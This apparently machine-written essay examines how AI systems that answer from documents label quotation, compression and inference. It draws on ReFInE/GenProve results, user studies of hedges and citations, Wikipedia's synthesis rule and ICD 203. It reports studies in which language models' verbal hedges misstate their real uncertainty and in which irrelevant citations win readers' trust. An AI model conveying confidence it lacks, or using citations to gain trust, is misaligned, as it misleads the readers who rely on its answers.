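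The paper lists 12,540, 5,256 and 4,838 "instances" in the three parts of the dataset. These are probably counts of triples, since ReFInE has about 22,000 triples and an average of 7.64 per answer, which makes roughly 2,900 answers. The reported percentages of correctly formatted outputs also fit a test set of 658 questions.

Training started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the supervised stage, the model learned to reproduce the reference answers with their tags. In the reinforcement stage, it wrote several answers to each question and earned a reward for each. The reward has two parts:

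*R* = α*R*(text) + β*R*(provenance)

The weights α and β set the balance between them. For the text part, a program matches each sentence the model writes with the most similar sentence in the reference answer and scores how much wording the two share in the same order. A sentence with no close enough match scores zero. The program then averages the scores.

For the provenance part, it goes the other way and looks for the closest generated sentence to each reference sentence. If *M* is the set of triples the model wrote and *T* the set in the reference, the score is:

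F1 = 2|*M* ∩ *T*| / (|*M*| + |*T*|)

A triple counts as a match only if the document, the sentence and the relation are all the same. The table applies this rule to sentence 4, where R6 is the register entry that repeats the expiry date.

| Triples the model writes | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 as inference, R2 as inference | 2 | 1 |
| R1 as inference, R2 as compression | 1 | 0.5 |
| R1 as inference, R6 as inference | 1 | 0.5 |
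| R1 as compression, R2 as compression | 0 | 0 |
| R4 as inference, R5 as inference | 0 | 0 |

R1 and R6 support the sentence as well as R1 and R2 do, but they lose half the score because the reference lists only one set of evidence. The effect is harsher in the last two rows, where a model that finds the right records but mislabels both scores no better than one that cites the cracks in the bridges.

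Both parts of the reward were necessary. Removing the provenance part lowered provenance F1 from 51.21 to 24.67. Removing the text part raised it to 60.32 but made the answers much less like the reference answers (BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, fell from 42.22 to 24.60).

Yet supervised training alone had reached an F1 of 50.48, so reinforcement learning added less than one point. It improved an automatic judge's ratings more, from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5.

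### GenProve against fourteen other models

The other models received instructions and one worked example. The table shows provenance F1 for GenProve and four of these models, followed by average human ratings on a scale of 0 to 5 for 200 test questions.

| Model | Provenance F1 | All provenance | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.21 | 3.83 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
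| GLM-4.5 | 44.55 | 2.90 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.92 | 3.23 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.53 | 2.63 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 17.88 | 3.17 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

GenProve had the best F1. It is built on Qwen3-8B, so its lead over that model shows how much training helped. It also had an advantage over the other models because it had learned the conventions of the dataset the test came from.

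All five models did far better on quotations than on inferences. Quotation is also the easiest relation in Wei and colleagues' heat map of F1 scores, but the ratings in their tables show the size of the gap more clearly. GenProve was rated 4.16 on quotations and 1.94 on inferences, and the gap was wider in the automatic judge's ratings, at 4.43 and 1.40.

The inference ratings partly reflect the scoring rules. If the reference answer used a relation and the model did not, the model got zero for that relation, even if it had cited good evidence under another label. Gemini's rating of 0.16 therefore probably means that Gemini hardly ever used the inference label where the reference answer did. It doesn't show that Gemini could not reason from the documents.

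GPT-5's result is the clearest sign that exact matching can mislead. Its F1 of 17.88 was less than half of Gemini's, but people rated its provenance almost as highly (3.17 against 3.23). GPT-5's wording also resembled the reference answers much less than Gemini's did. Most links in the reference are quotations, so a model that condenses a sentence the reference copied may correctly label its own sentence as compression and still get no match. GPT-5's F1 therefore mostly measures how closely it followed one particular answer, and is weak evidence of whether a reader could rely on its labels.

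### Labels that began with GPT-4o

Another weakness of both TROVE and ReFInE is that GPT-4o suggested the labels before people reviewed them. Reviewers can correct a suggestion, but they may accept a plausible one too readily.

TROVE's results indicate which mistakes to expect. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the final ones and found that it recognised only 299 of 672 inferences (44%) and labelled 311 (46%) as compressions. It also labelled 533 quotations as compressions. If ReFInE's reviewers did not correct such mistakes, the dataset would contain too few inferences, and models trained on it would learn to present conclusions as summaries. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that biases may remain, especially for inference.

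Labelling an inference as a summary is also the more harmful mistake for readers. If sentence 4 about Holt were labelled "summarised", a reader could reasonably assume that some record already compares the two dates. The opposite mistake only leads the reader to make an unnecessary check.

People find the distinction difficult too. Where several annotators labelled the same TROVE examples, their agreement on the relation was between 0.49 and 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two careful people might therefore disagree about some of the labels counted as model errors. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may label inferences better, but the boundary would be just as unclear.

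A sentence can be false even when all its labels are correct, because each label describes the link to a single source sentence. In an example from ReFInE's instructions, one answer sentence gives the date when a television series was renewed and the date when the new season began. Each date comes from its own source sentence, so both links count as quotations. A false connecting word, like the "before" that can join two exact quotations about Holt, would get no label. The experts who reviewed ReFInE checked the evidence as a whole and would have rejected such a sentence, but a reader who saw only the labels would have no warning.

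### Grading what the sources do not contain

Sentence 5 about the law might be true, useful or badly wrong, and "not in the sources" doesn't distinguish these cases. *FaithBench* (2024) presents a finer scheme for summaries written by ten language models. Annotators marked unsupported passages with one of three labels, which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains as follows:

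- **Unwanted:** the summary contradicts the article or adds something unsupported.
- **Benign:** the addition is absent from the article, but general knowledge supports it.
- **Questionable:** the annotators could not clearly classify it.

Sentence 5 would be benign if the town's law requires a licence, and unwanted if it does not. To decide, an annotator has to know the law, which is not in the file. *FaithBench* acknowledges that annotators agreed poorly on the benign and questionable labels, and this may be one reason why.

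Automatic detectors reached only about 50% accuracy on these summaries, which the researchers had chosen because detectors often disagreed about them. A later method, FaithJudge, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with the model o3-mini. But its task was to separate consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, which is easier than telling benign additions from unwanted ones.

Treating every addition as an error can also distort a test. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines benchmarks meant to measure whether answers are true, but whose labels record whether a reference text supports them. These labels wrongly marked 52.9% of correct answers as hallucinations. After the researchers removed the extra detail from the answers, the rate fell to 23.2%. The paper does not claim that truth is always the right standard, since a system that answers from documents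 may need to stay within them. Benchmarks therefore need separate labels for whether an answer is true and whether the reference text supports it.

The label "benign" suits researchers who can look up the facts. A system that applied it to its own sentences would be checking its memory against that same memory. It is more honest to tell readers that a statement is "not in the sources", and the system can add a source from elsewhere if it finds one.

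### Inferences of unequal strength

None of these schemes indicates how certain an inference is. TROVE's inference label covers both generalizations and deductions, so "The town's bridges have cracks" would get the same label as the count of 31 days, although the claim about the bridges is far less certain.

Naming the assumption in the label would be more useful than rating the inference "strong" or "weak", which would add another boundary for annotators to disagree about. "Inferred from R1 and R2, assuming that Holt did not renew" takes one line, and the resident can see from it that the next step is to ask the licensing office.

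## Whether to forbid inference or to flag it

A label such as "inferred from R1 and R2, assuming that Holt did not renew" helps only if readers notice it and act on it. If most don't, designers might do better to forbid the inference. Experiments with readers bear on this choice, although most tested hedging phrases and links, which only resemble such a label.

### The case for forbidding inference

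Someone who wants to forbid inference can argue as follows:

- Quotations are cheap to check.
- Most errors arise when a system infers.
- Readers overlook labels.
- A wrong label makes readers trust a statement that they should doubt.

Quotations are easy to check, while sentences that draw conclusions give the reader more sources to open. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, cited sentences averaged 1.90 citations in the entailed answers and 1.19 in the quoted ones. The best argument for forbidding inference is that a program can block every sentence that isn't an exact copy, but no program can yet guarantee that every inference is labeled correctly.

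However, a program can also recompute a sum from cited amounts or subtract one date from another. Keeping answers easy to check is therefore a reason to forbid inferences that require judgement to check, but not arithmetic.

The claim that errors come mostly from inference is partly right. Research agents that combined documents made far more mistakes than those that summarized one at a time. But in the medical answers that Zhang and colleagues tested, many unsupported details came from ordinary rewording, like the twelve weeks in the aspirin advice. Forbidding inference but allowing paraphrase would not have prevented those. The evidence supports strict limits on general conclusions drawn from many sources, where agents do worst, more than a ban on all inference.

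Whether readers overlook labels, and whether wrong labels mislead them, depends on how people behave.

### The case for flagging it

The argument for flagging inference is that banning it leaves questions unanswered, including roughly half of those in QASPER. If readers have to draw the missing conclusions themselves, nobody checks their reasoning. A flagged answer about Holt's licence gives both the conclusion and the assumption it depends on, that Holt has not renewed.

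The best reply is that a resident who draws the conclusion knows that it is their own inference, and may know something that isn't in the file. If Holt had shown the resident a new licence in February, quoting R1 and R2 would not mislead the resident. This reply is weaker for readers who have never thought about how licences work. The most direct test would compare readers who receive only the premises with readers who receive a flagged conclusion, but the experiments described below do not make that comparison.

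Labels can also help readers decide what to check. Suppose a report has 30 quoted sentences, one of which is misleading, and 10 inferred sentences, four of which are wrong. The reader has time to check ten sentences.

| How the reader chooses ten sentences | Errors found on average |
|---|---|
| At random, without labels | 1.25 |
| The ten labelled "inferred" | 4 |
| The five labelled "inferred", then five others at random, because the system mislabelled half the inferences | 2.4 |

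In this example, even poor labels nearly double the number of errors a reader finds, assuming that mislabelled inferences are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. But a reader who checks nothing will find no errors however the sentences are labelled, and one who treats every unlabelled sentence as safe will miss any errors in the mislabelled inferences.

### What readers do with hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional search engine. Some of these answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". People who saw the first-person phrase agreed with the search engine less often and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis attributed the improvement to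 less reliance on wrong answers, though people still accepted some of them. The impersonal phrase had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The researchers attached the hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. The hedges worked by making people more doubtful in general, which helps only if the system is wrong fairly often. Hedges that appeared mainly on doubtful answers should help more, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

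The exact wording of a hedge also matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I would say it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
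| "I know it's" | 100% |

All these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests each phrase had 25 responses, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, so readers do notice a hedge when it is part of the sentence.

Readers may react too strongly to expressions of doubt. Someone who is 95% certain could truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure", yet almost nobody relied on answers that began that way. If a system opened every inference with such a phrase, readers would reject many good ones, and the effect would be close to banning inference.

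A hedge also has to match how certain the model is. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and models from Google's Gemini family on factual questions. When prompted to express uncertainty, the models sometimes hedged, but their hedges did not match their uncertainty well. The paper concludes that language models cannot faithfully convey their uncertainty in words, but that claim is too broad to rest on a few models from 2024 or earlier.

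A provenance label avoids part of this problem because it describes the sources, not the model's confidence, so a reader can check it against the records.

### What readers do with links and marks

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 308 people were given difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model, some right and some wrong. The experiment varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of participants' final answers that were correct.

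| What came with the answer | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Links | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people agree with the system more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. But with links and no explanation, people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so some participants probably already believed the wrong answer.

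The best version depends on how reliable the system is. If it were right on half of such questions, links alone would lead to about 53% correct answers, and links with an explanation to about 52%. If it were right on 90% of them, links alone would lead to 69%, and links with an explanation to 74%. The argument for hiding explanations is therefore strongest when the system often makes mistakes.

Participants opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they had one. Some wrote that an answer was more credible simply because it had links. When the system was wrong, links raised people's average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, though most of those answers were still wrong.

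An experiment with a live chatbot supports the same worry. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed bad citations, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

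These results confirm that a mark can reassure people who never check what it refers to. They do not favour a ban on inference, though, because a quotation is also such a mark, and a quote-only system would gain the same unearned trust by attaching one that is exact but irrelevant. The advantage of quoting is that the reader sees the source's words without clicking. A system that flags inferences can offer this too by printing the quoted premises next to the conclusion.

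One finding from the 2025 experiment suggests that this would help. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People relied less on such answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Kim and colleagues had not planned the contradictions, and there were only three, but some readers used the stated premises to reject the conclusion.

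Marking support in more detail has had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits a chatbot's answers into claims and shows which claims the source papers support, which they don't, and what the answers left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts written by a language model, one with this interface and the other with ordinary citations.

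| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, and the other two were not. People trusted the model less but left just as much of its draft unchanged. Martin-Boyle and colleagues mention time pressure and the effort of learning a new interface as possible reasons.

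This study is the best evidence here that readers can understand a mark and still not act on it. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the study measured how many words people changed, regardless of whether the changes were good. Someone who found one false claim and fixed it by deleting "not" would appear to have relied almost completely on the draft, so the study can't show whether the marks helped people find errors.

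Labels might also distract readers from the reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments with and without logical fallacies. They were slightly less confident about the fallacious comments when no source label was shown (3.82 against 3.93), but the difference was not significant when one was. *Label Over Logic?* suggests that labels may inflate confidence regardless of the quality of the reasoning. This remains a guess, because the test of whether labels changed the effect of fallacies on confidence was not significant. The labels also named a comment's source, whereas a provenance label describes how a statement relates to its evidence.

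Readers seem to want that second kind of information. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study of eight people, one of whom complained that a passage offered as evidence looked "more like a search result than provenance", which should explain the answer. The study is too small to show how common this view is.

The experiments suggest putting the warning in the sentence. People responded strongly to hedges they had to read, but they seldom opened links and did not edit more when unsupported claims were marked. The studies used different tasks and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive. In Holt's case, it favours writing "Holt was unlicensed, unless the licence was renewed in February" over stating the conclusion plainly with a coloured mark beside it.

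### Wikipedia's rule against combining sources

Wikipedia bans inference across millions of articles. Under its no original research policy, as worded in April 2024, editors may not combine sources "to reach or imply a conclusion not explicitly stated by any source". An editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has already published that argument about the article's topic. The rule also covers combining separate parts of a single source.

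The policy's example is about the United Nations. Writing that the UN aims to keep the peace, *but* that there have been 160 wars since its creation, implies that it has failed. Writing that the UN aims to keep the peace *and* that there have been *only* 160 wars since its creation implies that it has succeeded. Both sentences use the same two facts, and Wikipedia allows neither unless a source has combined the facts in that way.

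Wikipedia's rule is looser than quote-only answering because it asks editors to summarise sources in their own words, but stricter because it forbids implied conclusions as well as stated ones. If a resident asks whether Holt was licensed and a system prints R1 and R2, it has obeyed the quote-only rule. An editor who put the same two facts together in an article would probably have broken Wikipedia's rule, since the pairing suggests that Holt was unlicensed.

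Wikipedia makes an exception for routine calculations if editors agree that the result is correct and meaningfully reflects the sources. Adding numbers, converting units and calculating someone's age are almost always acceptable, and editors may show their working in a footnote. They should not compare statistics from sources that used different methods. The exception would cover the total repair cost of 165,000 euros and George Harrison's age when his album came out.

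The exception is harder to apply to the 31 days between the expiry of Holt's licence and the inspection. Subtracting the dates is as routine as calculating an age, but "Holt inspected the bridge 31 days after the licence expired" also implies that Holt did something wrong. The sentence could be read strictly as forbidden synthesis or leniently as arithmetic. The requirement that a result be a "meaningful reflection of the sources" doesn't settle which reading is right, so editors would have to debate it.

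The rule makes sense for an encyclopedia. Its articles are written in a single voice for everyone, and readers seldom know who wrote a sentence or why. The policy is explicitly meant to limit how far editors can present their own views. It also rests on the assumption that important conclusions will eventually appear in published sources, so editors can wait for them.

A town's file is different because no historian is likely to publish an analysis of Holt's licence. If the system is forbidden to connect the two records, the resident may never find a source that does. The system can also print its premises and assumptions next to the conclusion, whereas an article normally presents only the result. Wikipedia exempts talk pages, where editors discuss what the sources show. An answer to one person that sets out its reasoning and invites correction is more like a talk page than an article.

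There are also reasons to be stricter with a system than with an editor. Other editors can challenge a Wikipedia article, and they have templates to warn readers of suspected synthesis until someone repairs it, but often only the resident will see the system's answer. The resident may also copy "Holt was unlicensed" into a letter of complaint without the label or the premises, which is another reason to put the assumption in the sentence itself.

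### How US intelligence analysts separate evidence from judgement

Intelligence agencies cannot forbid inference, because officials ask them about things that no document states. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies (ODNI), requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. An assumption is something supposed in order to frame or support an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

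Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong, and where appropriate name the signs that would change their judgement. Applied to Holt, the result might be:

- **Information:** Holt's licence expired on 31 January 2025, and Holt inspected Alder Bridge on 3 March.
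- **Assumptions:** Both records concern the same Holt, who did not renew before the inspection.
- **Judgement:** Holt was very likely unlicensed on the day of the inspection.
- **What would change it:** A renewal dated before 3 March.

The directive defines "very likely" as 80% to 95% and "likely" as 55% to 80%. The example earlier assumed a 2% doubt about the name and a 15% doubt about a renewal, so its conclusion is at least 83% probable, which fits "very likely". With fixed percentages, readers don't have to guess what "probably" means. The labels are also easier to test, because someone can later count how many "very likely" judgements turned out to be true.

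According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, agencies struggled with the 2007 version of the directive because it required analysts to state their level of confidence without defining the levels. Agencies and analysts used "confidence" inconsistently as a result. The current version lists possible grounds for confidence, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but still doesn't define "high confidence". Designers who invent a label such as "strong inference" can expect the same difficulty.

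The directive also tells analysts they "should not avoid difficult judgments" in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. This is the opposite of Wikipedia's priority because the directive is written for a different reader, an official who has to decide something and will reach some conclusion even if the analyst offers none. The resident is in a similar position when deciding whether to complain about the inspection.

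ICD 203 shows that a large organisation can require this kind of labelling, but it doesn't show that labelling leads to better decisions. Analysts under ICD 203 also receive training every year, and reviewers regularly evaluate their reports. A language model that only uses the same headings has neither safeguard.

### Rules between a ban and free inference

A designer can forbid some inferences and flag others, depending on how a reader or a program could check the conclusion and how much harm a mistake could do.

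| Kind of conclusion | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Allow it with the formula printed and every input cited | Repairs cost 165,000 euros from 2023 to 2025 |
| Deduction | Allow it if every premise has a citation | The licence that expired on 31 January had expired before the inspection, if a register shows that there is only one inspector named Holt |
| Probable inference | Allow it if the sentence names the assumption | Holt was unlicensed, unless the licence was renewed in February |
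| A conclusion that would be costly if wrong and that the reader can't check | Refuse to conclude, and show the relevant quotations | Whether a heavy lorry can safely cross Alder Bridge |

The rule for arithmetic resembles Wikipedia's exception, but the system must always show its working. The rule for deductions requires a citation even for premises that readers normally supply themselves. Without the register, for example, the statement about the expired licence would rest on an assumption about the name and would belong in the third row. Claims of absence also belong there, with a record of the search, as do most general claims, with a list of the studies.

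Worledge and colleagues likewise recommend different levels of freedom for different uses. In their survey of 200 people, users preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and language models without citations for lower-stakes research. The survey shows what people prefer, but not which tool gives them better answers.

The last row needs a way to decide when a mistake is too costly. Let *e* be the probability that the conclusion is wrong, *B* the benefit of a right answer, *L* the loss if the reader acts on a wrong one, and *c* the share of wrong answers that readers catch. If a refusal counts as zero and checking costs nothing, the system should answer when:

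(1 − *e*)*B* > *e*(1 − *c*)*L*

Suppose a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. If readers catch no errors, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 5%. If they catch 90% of errors, that limit rises to about 34%. But if a quarter of readers open a source and catch every error, while the rest catch none, the limit is only 6.6%. A designer should therefore set the limit by how often readers actually check, which is much less often than they could.

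Refusing too readily is also a mistake. The formula gives a refusal a value of zero, but a resident who gets no answer may guess, and the guess may be worse than the system's inference. For the question about the lorry, the system should show R4, which reports cracks, explain that the file contains no load limit, and refer the resident to the town's engineers. If it only refused, the resident would not learn that engineers had found cracks.
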